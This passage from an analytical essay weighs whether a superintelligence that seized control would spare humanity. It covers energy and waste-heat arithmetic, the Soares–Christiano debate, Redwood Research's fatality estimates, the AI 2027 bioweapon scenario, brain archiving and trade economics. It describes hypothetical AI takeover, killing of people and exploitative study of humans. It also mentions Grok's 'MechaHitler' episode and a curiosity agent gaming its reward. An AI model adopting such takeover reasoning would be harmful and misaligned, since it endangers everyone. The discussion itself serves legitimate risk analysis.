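The loss of sunlight is a greater danger. As Soares points out, the Earth would freeze if an agent enclosed the Sun, even if the agent wanted nothing from the Earth. It might also take the Sun apart. *On eating the sun* describes the Sun as a store of matter and energy for building computers, and notes that it holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us. An agent that dismantled it would have to provide another source of light and heat to keep people alive here.

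### When the Earth is all it has

Sparing people would take one part in 2.2 billion of the agent's energy only if it already controlled the Sun's whole output. A new superintelligence would have only the Earth, where people need the same land, water and sunlight as its machines. At that stage, sparing people could mean giving up a large part of what it had.

Waste heat could make the Earth uninhabitable even if the agent left people their land. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose it only by radiating it into space. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W. Suppose industry released the same amount again. The power that an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to lose twice as much heat the Earth would have to become hotter by a factor of

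2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19.

The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvins, or 15°C. Multiplying by 1.19 gives about 342 kelvins, or 69°C.

The real outcome would be worse, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. A hot, wet atmosphere can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre, but the Earth would have to lose about 470. The oceans would keep heating until they boiled away. That would take more than a thousand years, but people would die long before then. If the extra heat stayed in the top hundred metres of the sea, the water would at first warm by about 25 degrees a year.

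Industry would have to use about 6,000 times as much power as it does today to release that much heat. An industry of self-copying machines that doubled every year would get there in less than 13 years. At about 60 times today's power use, its heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air.

These figures apply to energy from nuclear reactions or from sunlight beamed down from space. Machines that ran on the sunlight already falling on Earth would add much less heat, since most of that light would have warmed the ground anyway. But if solar panels covered the ground, people couldn't grow crops.

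The agent could avoid most of this by moving its industry into space early. Lifting a million tonnes of machinery clear of the Earth's gravity takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ J, which humanity uses in less than an hour. Even if the launchers wasted 99% of their energy, today's power supply could provide enough in four days. If the machinery could then build more of itself from the Moon or Mercury, the agent could grow there without heating the Earth. Doing this for people's sake would take few of the agent's resources, but an indifferent agent would do it only if it helped with something else.

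### Would a little concern be enough?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, complained that the argument lacked numbers. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI, he argued, because developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate. He thought that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by something more like a month than a year.

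If sparing us would take so few resources, even a very slight preference about people would outweigh the loss. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that to preserve the environment or to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, agreed with him almost entirely. Soares had argued that people left alive might build a rival superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than watching them. Shulman replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human being and still use far less than a trillionth of its resources.

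A month's delay is a tiny loss to a patient agent, since a month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years, but a much bigger loss to an impatient one. An agent that discounts the future by 1% a year loses about one part in 1,200 of the value of its plans if it delays them all by a month, which is more than 800,000 times as much as a billionth. So a superintelligence's degree of patience matters a great deal, and Hanson had pressed Clemmensen on this question in 1996.

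Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes three ways of sparing people. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. Keeping people physically alive in a shelter would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might choose one of the last two. It might boil the oceans while people lived in a shelter, or scan their brains and discard their bodies.

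Keeping humanity alive in a shelter could take far fewer resources than leaving us a planet. Even if crops turned only a thousandth of the light they received into food, feeding everyone would take about half a per cent of the sunlight that now reaches the Earth.

Redwood Research gives two reasons besides impatience why an AI that cared slightly about people might still not spare them. Several AIs might be racing one another and fail to agree on a pause, in which case any AI that spared people would lose a substantial share of its resources. Or an AI might never act on its concern, just as people and organisations often neglect easy things that they care about only a little.

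Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs gain almost nothing as a group if they all develop a few days faster, but one that gets a few days ahead of its rivals may end up with much more than they do. He also worries that weaker AIs might kill many people while seizing power, and that an AI might have some other preference that conflicts with our survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre. He thinks each of these is more likely than an AI killing us for resources because it doesn't care about us at all.

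### How likely is a little concern?

Christiano and Soares continued the argument in the comments beneath *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), another of Soares's essays. Christiano argued that human beings care a little about what weaker creatures want, even powerless ones. Humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on them, and is our only example of a highly intelligent species. He therefore found it strange to be confident that an AI would care less than a millionth as much as we do. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to appear kind, which might make some concern for people more likely.

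Soares thinks that human kindness depends on details of our history. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he argues that something else could have served the same purpose for our ancestors. He also doubts that an agent's concern for us would take a form we would like. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into beings that understood friendship. An AI with a similar attitude to people might spend the trillionth of its resources on changing them into something it preferred.

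Another participant in the discussion beneath *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* liked chickens and would have given a large part of his own resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Others suspected that an AI that thought for long enough would stop favouring existing minds and prefer better ones it could create. Leitl's reply to Hughes raises the same problem.

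Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they try something else. An AI that wanted to respect people's wishes wouldn't need a perfect theory of those wishes to know that they would rather not die. He also doubted that human beings would lose nearly all their kindness to existing creatures if they thought about it more. This is a good answer to the claim that concern has to take exactly the right form, but it depends on the AI caring about what people want. The person who liked chickens had a different kind of concern, wishing them well without much caring whether there were any.

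Slight preferences could also be harmful. One reader asked why an AI that might care a trillionth about people's wishes might not also enjoy exercising power over others by the same amount. Christiano agreed that an AI might well have preferences that conflict with ours. He objected only to predicting its behavior as though it had no preferences about people at all.

By the end of the exchange, Soares had come to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people alive and alter them to suit itself. He also accepted that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in exactly the right way.

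Redwood Research estimates about an 85% chance that AIs that had seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, including the prospect of being rewarded for it by other beings. It gives about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that people survive the growth of industry for this reason. After adding other dangers, such as deaths during the takeover itself, it expects about half of all people to die and gives a 25% chance of extinction. It describes the subject as very speculative. A reader who accepted much of the reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Most of the disagreement comes from this probability, which nobody has a way to measure.

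### The condition both sides accept

A superintelligence would spare people only if it valued keeping them more than whatever it had to give up to do so. Soares says that an AI would have to enjoy having people around more than it would enjoy anything it could make out of them. Christiano agrees that an AI with all the power and no preference about people would have no reason to protect them. But he expects people to have a fair chance of being spared, because he thinks the AI would have to give up very little to keep them and may well place some value on doing so.

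The comparison may also have to include the resources needed to bring people back. *Epistle to the successor*, an appeal addressed to a future superintelligence, argues that preserving the biosphere might take fewer resources than destroying it and restoring it later. This argument would persuade an agent that thought it might want the biosphere again, so V can be positive even for an agent that has no use for people yet.

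Hughes's argument from diversity has to supply a value for V. Once the agent's industry is spread across the solar system, a billionth of its resources might be enough. But people have to survive until then, and the agent would gain the most from using the Earth while it had nothing else. If it discovered the benefits of human diversity only after it had enclosed the Sun, people would probably already be gone.

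## Would it learn more by keeping us than by taking us apart?

Hughes called people "unique informational structures". His argument is strongest if a superintelligence could learn something from living people that it could not learn without them. Being unique is not enough, because a heap of gravel is unique too.

### Information, complexity and depth

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured the information in an outcome by how surprising it is. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. Picking out one living person from 8.2 billion takes only 33 bits, fewer than a computer normally uses to store a five-letter word. Specifying the exact state of every molecule in a litre of air at room temperature takes about 8 × 10²³ bits. Engineers can use Shannon's measure to work out how much a channel has to carry, but he acknowledged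 that it ignores what the message means.

In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov and others proposed a measure for single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million 1s and the first million digits of pi both have low complexity, because short programs can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. By this measure, noise is more complex than a novel or a brain, so the measure doesn't support Hughes's argument.

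The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a more suitable measure in 1988. His example was an almanac that lists the positions of the Moon and planets. It contains hardly more information than the laws of motion and the starting positions, but it saves the reader the work of calculating. Bennett called the amount of such work an object's logical depth. For a string x it is

D(x) = the smallest T(p) such that p prints x and |p| − |p*| < s.

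Here T(p) is the time the program p takes to run, |p| is its length in bits, p* is the shortest program that prints p, and s is a small allowance. The condition excludes programs that are fast only because they contain the answer ready-made. Noise is shallow, because a program that lists it is already as short as possible and runs quickly. A million 1s are shallow too. An object is deep if it has a short explanation but computing the object from that explanation takes a long time.

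Living things are good candidates for depth, since evolution worked on them for billions of years. Bennett also proved that no quick process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, except by extraordinary luck. If people are deep, a superintelligence that destroyed them without keeping any information about them could not quickly recover that information, however clever it was.

Depth supports Hughes's word "informational" better than his word "unique", because people have most of their depth in common. Two people's DNA differs at only about one letter in a thousand. Each brain also contains a lifetime of learning, but that learning took far less computing than evolution did. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain does the work of 10 trillion computer instructions a second. At that rate, it carries out about 10²² instructions in its first 32 years. Even the lowest estimate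 below of the computing required to evolve brains is more than 10¹⁶ times as large. A superintelligence that wanted depth would therefore lose very little if one person died while others survived, but an enormous amount if everyone died.

### Could it make the information again?

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2012 how much computing it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence. They imagined simulating about 10²⁵ neurons, mostly in insects and other small animals, through a billion years of evolution. To finish in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail such a simulation would need.

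Today's best AI chips perform roughly 10¹² operations per joule. On the highest figure, a superintelligence using such chips and the Sun's whole output would need about 260,000 years to repeat evolution once. If it made the chips a hundred thousand times more efficient, which physics appears to allow, it would need 2.6 years. Even then, it would use as much energy as it would lose by letting sunlight reach the Earth for nearly six billion years.

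At the lowest figure, the same efficient chips would use only as much energy as the Earth receives in five hours. So we can't tell from the estimate whether it would be easier for the agent to spare people or to evolve something like them again.

The real amount could also lie outside the range. Shulman and Bostrom counted the neurons but not the bodies and landscapes around them. They also pointed out that observers could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so Earth's history does not show how often evolution produces it. The agent might have to repeat the process many times. But evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, so an engineer could probably skip much of the process.

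A repeat of evolution might produce another clever animal, but it would not recreate the English language or anyone who had ever lived. That substitute might be enough for an agent that wanted to learn about minds in general, but not for one that wanted to learn about human history.

### Zoos and replays

The idea that advanced minds might keep lesser ones as a source of knowledge is older than the Extropians list. It arose from the absence of any visible aliens, a puzzle that also troubled Yudkowsky in 1999. In 1973 the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that aliens had set our region aside as a zoo or nature reserve. He thought that the animals in a perfect zoo would not know they had keepers, so his hypothesis predicts that we will never find the aliens, which makes it very hard to test.

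Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris argued in 1977 that a civilisation able to travel between the stars would have little use for anything on Earth except what we know or might discover. If the visitors gave us all their knowledge, we would absorb it and stop making discoveries of our own, which would destroy the only thing here that was valuable to them. They would do better to wait until we had developed far enough to add something to what they knew.

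Kuiper and Morris make a better argument than Hughes's single sentence, because they explain what the stronger party gains and why it should leave people free. But their argument fits aliens better than a superintelligence built on Earth. The aliens have a home elsewhere, so waiting takes almost none of their resources, whereas a new superintelligence would need the planet people live on. A machine trained on human writing would already have much of our knowledge. Unless it hid, people would also know it existed and start learning from it, which would spoil the independence that the aliens wanted to protect.

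Moravec thought a later civilisation would keep creatures' knowledge and dispense with the creatures themselves. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) wrote that dolphins, elephants and whales must have "unique and hard-won information" in their genes, brain structures and memories. Hughes used a very similar phrase ten years later. But Moravec proposed copying the information into computers. He thought it might be safer in data banks spread through the universe, because genes and ideas often die out on Earth when conditions change.

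Moravec expected much the same for people. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), machines and transformed humans compete in space, and one that falls behind is likely to be "eaten". The winner reuses the loser's matter and energy, along with any useful thoughts. Moravec warned that this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth. He also expected the new beings to become astronomically more diverse than life on Earth. Leitl said the same of rearranged atoms.

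Extropy readers already knew a gentler version from Moravec (1992), which appeared there in March 1993. *Pigs in Cyberspace* imagined a universe rebuilt as a computer network and full of minds as far above ours as ours are above bacteria. If one of them thought about a human being from the distant past in enough detail, that person would be alive again inside the thought. Even if such minds devoted a tiny fraction of their effort to the past, they would replay our whole history many times, and Moravec concluded that we are almost certainly in a replay now.

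Moravec admitted that some replays would be embellished or entirely invented. An accurate replay requires information about the people in it, and most of that information disappears when they die unless somebody has recorded their brains. So the minds in his story could learn about history from a replay without keeping people alive, but only if someone had first saved a record of that history.

### Musk's claim

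Elon Musk revived the argument in 2023, when he founded the AI company xAI. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes him as wanting to build a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI. He expected such an AI to favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

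In February 2026 Musk defended the idea in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny increase in robots or solar cells, while the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity" and never see how people might develop. Hughes had made the same comparison in 1999, between a little raw material and a lot of information. Musk didn't claim to be certain that Grok, xAI's model, would keep to its mission of understanding the universe. He also thinks people will not be able to control machines vastly more intelligent than they are.

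Musk is right that the gain would be small for a machine that could use the whole solar system, though not for one that still depended on the Earth. Patel objected that Musk was comparing people with rocks and identical robots, when an AI could turn the same atoms into something more interesting than either. Musk answered that understanding requires scope as well as scale, meaning many kinds of thing and not just many copies of one. Patel then pointed out that the AI could make a million different varieties of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asking why an AI that wanted variety wouldn't simply make AIs that differed from one another.

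Musk's answer about scope is stronger than his critics acknowledge. Someone who studies one subject usually learns less from each additional year, so a curious agent has reason to spread its effort over many subjects. Humanity might get a share of that effort even if it was far from the most interesting subject, and people could live on a very small share. But the agent would then want to study people as efficiently as possible, which may not require keeping them alive.

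Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise that a superintelligence would be curious in the human sense. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares curiosity to a human chess player's determination, which a chess program doesn't need in order to win. A superintelligence could likewise test hypotheses because the results were useful, and stop when they no longer were. Even if it did value fascination, it could almost certainly use its matter and energy to make something more fascinating than human beings. *Resources for Chapter 5*, also in the supplement, states the general principle that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

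They add that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire, for truth or anything else. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* cites an example from 2025, when xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This shows how far behaviour can stray from a request for truth, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want, because xAI had changed a written instruction, not trained a new final goal.

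### What would a curious machine be curious about?

Alexander's reply includes a more specific version of this problem. Suppose a company rewards an AI for acting curious, and the AI explores ruined cities and the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to want knowledge of every atom in the solar system, a goal it could meet very well by emptying the solar system so that nothing unknown was left there. Or it may have learned to seek complexity. People are more complex than moon rocks, but random noise is more complex than people, so the AI might replace people with noise.

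Alexander called this example exaggerated, but researchers have seen a mild form of it. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues reported on software agents rewarded for finding things they couldn't predict. In one experiment, an agent had to find its way through a virtual maze. When the researchers put a television on the wall and let the agent change the channel at random, its progress slowed drastically. The agent couldn't predict each new picture, so it could earn rewards by changing the channel.

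The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a remedy, which was to reward an agent for improving its predictions rather than for being surprised. Such an agent stops seeking out noise because its predictions of noise never improve. But it also stops seeking out anything it has finished learning, so it would stay interested in people only until its predictions of them stopped improving.

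Rewarding logical depth would also exclude noise, but a machine can produce deep objects by running long calculations and keeping the results. Leitl's replacement objection therefore applies to depth as well as diversity, because an agent that wanted as much depth as possible would want more computers and could use human atoms to help build them.

### The record objection

Even if the agent wants the information in people, it can store that information without keeping them alive. This is the record objection, and Bennett's measure makes it stronger, because a deep object takes a long time to produce from scratch but very little time to copy. If people are deep, the agent has a strong reason not to destroy them before recording them, but hardly any reason to keep them afterwards.

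The record would be small. Moravec estimated that a human brain could be encoded in less than 10¹⁵ bits, and that storage might need only 100 atoms per bit. For 8.2 billion people that makes

8.2 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁵ × 100 ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ atoms.

If the atoms used to store the information in every living person's brain were carbon, they would weigh 16 kg, and two human bodies would contain enough. Moravec allowed a thousand times as much storage for a person's body and surroundings, which would bring the total to 16 tonnes.

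Moravec may have greatly underestimated how many bits it takes to store a brain. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published an electron-microscope map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes, or about 10¹⁶ bits. A whole brain has about 1.2 million times that volume, so images of the same quality would take up about 10²² bits, ten million times Moravec's figure. At his storage density, images of every living person's brain would need about 220,000 tonnes of carbon, which is still only a quarter of one per cent of the carbon in human bodies.

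| What the agent keeps | Material it needs | Continuous power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A record of every brain, at Moravec's estimate | 16 kg of carbon | Almost none |
| Microscope images of every brain | 220,000 tonnes of carbon | Almost none |
| The brains themselves, frozen in deep space | About 10 million tonnes | Almost none |
| Everyone alive | 500 million tonnes of people, and a habitat | 800 gigawatts for their bodies, and far more to grow their food |

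A scan might not be enough, because electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but do not identify most of the molecules in them, and an agent may not know in advance which details it will need. This is a good reason to keep the original, but the agent would not have to keep it alive. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that an AI might preserve our brains "in amber" as a record of what Earth was like. Everyone's brains, frozen together, would make a cube about 220 metres on a side, and the agent could examine them again whenever it thought of a new question.

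*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In one, AIs that have taken control come to regard people as an obstacle and kill almost everybody with biological weapons in 2030. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for possible study or revival, and data centres and laboratories fill the Earth. The scenario shows how an AI could preserve a great deal of human information without a single person surviving, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

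Alexander had described something similar in his reply to Musk. He predicted that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and use the scans to run simulations. Once it had learned what it wanted to know about intelligent life, it would take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

### What living people add

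A record contains nothing that happens after the agent makes it, whereas living people continue to have children, start religions and invent slang. They also respond to new situations, which a stored brain cannot do. Musk's remark about seeing how humanity develops is therefore a better argument for keeping us than his remark about losing information.

A simulation built from the archive might supply much of this, though. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ instructions a second, today's most efficient chips could simulate everyone's brain on roughly 80 gigawatts, a tenth of the power that human bodies use. Many researchers think the figure for a brain is at least a hundred times higher, in which case the simulation would use at least ten times as much power as our bodies until chips improved. The agent could restart the simulation from the same moment, change one thing and compare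 the results, which it cannot do with the real world.

The simulated history would soon differ from what living people would have done. That would matter only if the agent wanted to know what these particular people would do, and its decisions seem unlikely to depend on that once people could no longer affect its plans. It would need some living people to check the simulation's accuracy, but probably not all eight billion.

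The rarer the traits the agent wants to learn about, the more people it needs. If a fraction f of the population has a trait, the chance that a random sample of n people contains nobody who has it is (1 − f)ⁿ. A sample of 5,000 would almost certainly include someone with a trait found in one person in a hundred, but it would have a 99.5% chance of missing a trait found in one in a million. To have a 95% chance of including the rarer trait, the agent would need about three million people, which is less than one two-thousandth of humanity.

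Alexander suggested that an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then rely on simulations. By this calculation, it would miss a lot. A random sample of that size would also leave out most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, since many have only a few thousand speakers. But the AI could deliberately include a few speakers of each language. The value of studying another person therefore falls quickly as the sample grows, though it reaches zero only if that person has nothing rare that the AI wants to study.

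The best argument for keeping everyone alive is that extinction can't be undone. An agent that is still learning what it wants to know might give up some resources to avoid a loss it could later regret. The argument would be most persuasive early on, when the agent's scans were crude and its simulations unreliable. But that is also when it would have the most use for the Earth, and it could protect itself against regret by keeping frozen brains and a living population of a few million.

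### Kept for study

People might suffer if a superintelligence kept them for study. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep half of humanity happy and use the other half as a control group. It might also put people in tanks to see how they reacted. Even if it studied flourishing people first, it would eventually learn what it could from them and might then move on to other experiments. Alexander notes that scientists have kept colonies of contented rats and then gone back to less pleasant experiments.

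When Patel pointed out that people do not try to expand the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that we have set up protected areas for them and chosen not to exterminate them. Both are true, but chimpanzees have not done well. There may have been a million in 1900, and there are now probably fewer than 300,000, largely because people have hunted them and cleared their forests. American laboratories also used captive chimpanzees in medical research for decades, until government restrictions largely ended the practice in 2015. People protected chimpanzees partly out of concern for them, which is different from curiosity and often conflicts with it.

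Yudkowsky and Soares think that being kept as historical relics would be horrible too. The most plausible way they can imagine for people to go on living is also not a happy ending in their view. An AI would keep a record of people and sell a copy to aliens it meets, and the aliens would run the copies for their own purposes.

Kuiper and Morris's aliens would be much better keepers, because they want to know what people do when nobody interferes. A superintelligence with the same interest would have a reason to leave people free. It would also have a reason to protect them from one another's weapons only when it could do so unnoticed. But if it also wanted to know how people respond to a famine or a new religion, it would have to cause one.

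## Would it gain from other minds as partners?

People would probably fare better as partners than as specimens. An agent that benefits from what people make or notice has a reason to keep them healthy and leave them to their work. In 1999 More expected a superintelligence to find such partners useful, while den Otter thought it would need none. The economic principle of comparative advantage seems to support More's view, because someone who is worse at everything can still be worth trading with.

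### Trading with a mind that does everything better

Suppose that in an hour a superintelligence with a fixed amount of hardware can either write 1,000 programs or repair 100 machines, while a human crew can either write one program or repair ten machines.

| | Programs per hour | Repairs per hour | Programs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human crew | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

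The superintelligence is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten programs for every machine it repairs, while the crew gives up only a tenth of a program. Both sides gain if they trade at any rate between those two. At one program per repair, the crew fixes ten machines in an hour and receives ten programs, when it could have written only one. The superintelligence uses the six minutes it would have spent on those repairs to write 100 programs, and keeps 90 after giving the crew ten.

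In economists' terms, the crew has a comparative advantage in repairs because it gives up less than the superintelligence does to make them. A wider gap in ability would not necessarily end the trade. If the superintelligence could write a million programs an hour, it would give up 10,000 of them for each repair it made, so it would gain even more by hiring the crew.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this to an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every task, including looking after its own computers. It might still give people something in return for maintaining the server racks, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, because any computing power it used to steer repair robots would be lost to the search for primes. There are infinitely many primes, so it would always have a better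 use for that computing power.

### The sunlight that feeds one person

The textbook example assumes that the crew will be there whether or not anyone hires it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky objects that Ricardo's law, as economists call the result, therefore can't show that the stronger party will let the weaker one live. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. The law also doesn't imply that European settlers would have become richer by trading with Native Americans than by driving them out because, as Yudkowsky points out, the land could be worth more to the settlers than any work its inhabitants could do for them.

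The same comparison for one person today starts with her food. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or 2,000 square metres per person. A square metre of ground receives about 200 watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night and the seasons, so one person's share receives 400 kilowatts. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that light into electricity would produce 80 kilowatts.

Suppose that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Today's best chips could run one simulation on about a kilowatt, and her share of the cropland could power 80 simulations day and night. Together they would work as many hours as 340 people working 40 hours a week. If the agent needed physical labor more than thinking, it could instead run 160 robots that used 500 watts each.

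She could still find work, as Ricardo's law suggests, but her wage would be tiny. If energy is the only thing in short supply, no employer will pay her more for a 40-hour week than it would spend running a simulated worker for the same time. That wage would buy about 1/340 of the sunlight needed to grow her food. She would starve, even though both sides gained from every hour she worked.

Let w be what the agent gains each year by trading with her, after paying her. Let s be what it would gain each year by using her land and sunlight itself, and k what it would have to spend once to take them, including any fighting and the new panels. Over T years, trade beats taking if

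w × T > s × T − k, or w + k/T > s.

The term k/T shrinks as T grows. An agent that plans far ahead therefore gains more by trading than by taking only if her work is worth more to it each year than her land and sunlight are.

Salib and Goldstein accept much of this. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They hope instead for an AI that has plenty of energy but too few chips. Such an AI could easily feed human workers, who need energy but not chips, and every chip they freed for more important work would be valuable to it. The wage in the farmland example would then be far higher, because an employer could not simply buy another simulated worker.

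That seems a fair description of the near future, since a chip factory takes years to build. It's less convincing for a superintelligence whose machines can make more machines, because the superintelligence could turn energy and ordinary matter into chips. Salib and Goldstein expect a powerful AI to overcome an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors. But fusion power also ends up as waste heat, so an AI with unlimited fuel could still compete with us for a cool planet.

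Yudkowsky adds that even if a superintelligence wanted what people offer, they would be worth the sunlight they use only if no machine running on the same energy could provide the same thing. A billionaire who would enjoy your biscuit still won't pay you $77 for it if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence could make its own supplier of almost anything.

### Can a varied team beat the best minds?

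A superintelligence might gain from partners with an unusual way of thinking. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem often summed up as "diversity trumps ability". It concerns a team whose members work on a problem in turn. Each member starts from the answer the last one reached, improves it as far as they can and passes it on, until nobody can improve it further.

A weak member can help a team. In an invented example, a problem has four possible answers, worth 1, 2, 3 and 10 points, and the team is equally likely to start from any of them.

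| Solver | Where the solver gets stuck | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | At 3 | 8.25 |
| Bob | At 1 and 3 | 6 |
| Cat | At 1 and 2 | 5.75 |

Each solver finds the best answer from all the other starting points. Ann and Bob are the two best solvers, but as a team they average 8.25, no better than Ann alone, because Bob gets stuck wherever she does. Ann and Cat always reach 10 because Cat, despite having the lowest score, can move on from the one answer where Ann gets stuck.

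Hong and Page make four main assumptions. No solver ever makes an answer worse. No solver finds the best answer from every starting point. Somebody in the population can improve any answer short of the best. One solver is better on average than all the others. They then draw a large pool of solvers at random, with repeats allowed, and compare a team of its top performers with a random team of the same size. If the pool is big enough, copies of the best solver fill the whole top team, and they all get stuck in the same places. A large random team almost certainly includes every kind of solver, and a team that does always reaches the best answer.

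In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has hardly any mathematical content, since it more or less assumes that the random team can solve the problem and the copies can't. Hong and Page had also run a computer experiment in which solvers searched a ring of random numbers for the highest one. Thompson thought the experiment showed the advantages of randomness, not diversity, and objected to treating its quantities as if they were human qualities. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain why the random teams did well.

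Whether diversity or ability matters more makes little difference to people, because a superintelligence could supply both. In Hong and Page's model, diversity means only that solvers search in different ways, and a programmer can write thousands of different search rules in an afternoon. People would be useful only where every mind the superintelligence could build got stuck and a human didn't. The theorem assumes that some solver in the population can always help, but it gives no reason to think that solver would be human.

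Very strong minds can have blind spots, though. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 out of 15 games of Go against a program that was stronger than any professional. He surrounded its stones in a way that the program missed but a good human player would have noticed. An agent with weaknesses like this might want someone around who thinks differently. But Pelrine had learned the trick from another program, which researchers had trained to look for flaws. That program didn't need to be good at Go in general to find it.

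Hong and Page also assume that everyone on the team ranks the answers in the same way. People would not share the goals of a superintelligence that was indifferent to them, so they might deliberately give it a worse answer. The superintelligence would have to check their work or ask only for help it could easily verify, such as a proof.

### Protection by a law that the strong need

A person who owned her 2,000 square metres, and could rely on others to respect her ownership, wouldn't need to earn her food. She could grow it on part of the land and lease the rest for solar panels. She would depend on property law more than on the value of her work.

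Hanson (2009) thinks people should rely on law in this way. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares a future full of very capable robots to a foreign country where you have to retire. You would have few skills to sell there. You would want the people to respect your property, but wouldn't much care how they answered a survey about their values. He argues that if the robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves, our "retirement income" could buy a comfortable place from which to watch.

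A rule that protects the weak can also serve the strong. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers a large group in which no member is stronger than all the rest combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until another one forms. Under law, everyone commits in advance to side with whoever is attacked, and the agents need not be kind for this to work. An agent that wants to rob a minority must secretly win over a majority, and anyone it approaches has reason to report it, because helping to hide the plot is also an offence.

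The robbers also have to consider who might be robbed next. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why workers don't kill retirees, whom they might see as "useless parasites". He answers that such a plan would be hard to organise, and that if it succeeded, everyone would have more reason to fear a second round.

Suppose that robbing people would make each strong agent richer by a fraction f of what it already owns. Organising the robbery uses up a fraction c, and the precedent raises the agent's own chance of later losing everything by q. The robbery pays only if

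f > q + c.

Once industry has spread across the solar system, taking the Earth's sunlight would add so little that f would be less than half a billionth. An agent would then leave people alone if robbing them raised its own risk of ruin by even one in a billion. While industry is still confined to the Earth, f might be a half or more, and the law would have to be much stronger to protect anyone.

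This is a better argument for sparing people than any based on their labour or insight, because it works even if they are useless. But it depends heavily on q. Workers tolerate retirees partly because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. If everyone can see that humans are a special case, attacking them sets no precedent for attacking anyone else, and q may be close to zero.

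Readers of Hanson's post objected that genocide has not been rare. The treatment of Native Americans shows how one group can keep a law among its members while robbing others. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans had a right to occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers, since the European nations that "discovered" the continent had acquired the ultimate title. Settlers continued to enforce their contracts with one another. Michael Lorrey made a similar comparison on the Extropians list, in the debate on Vinge's ideas among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He told people who feared being left behind that there would always be "niches and reservations and uses" for them, as there were for "savages".

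To avoid such a dividing line, Hanson would integrate the machines into human society, where they would live under the same institutions and have human friends and customers. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* likewise favours a wide range of robots and mixtures of human and robot, and warns against giving each group its own laws. Integration might work while people still have something to contribute, but it would be harder to keep up once the machines did nearly all their business with one another.

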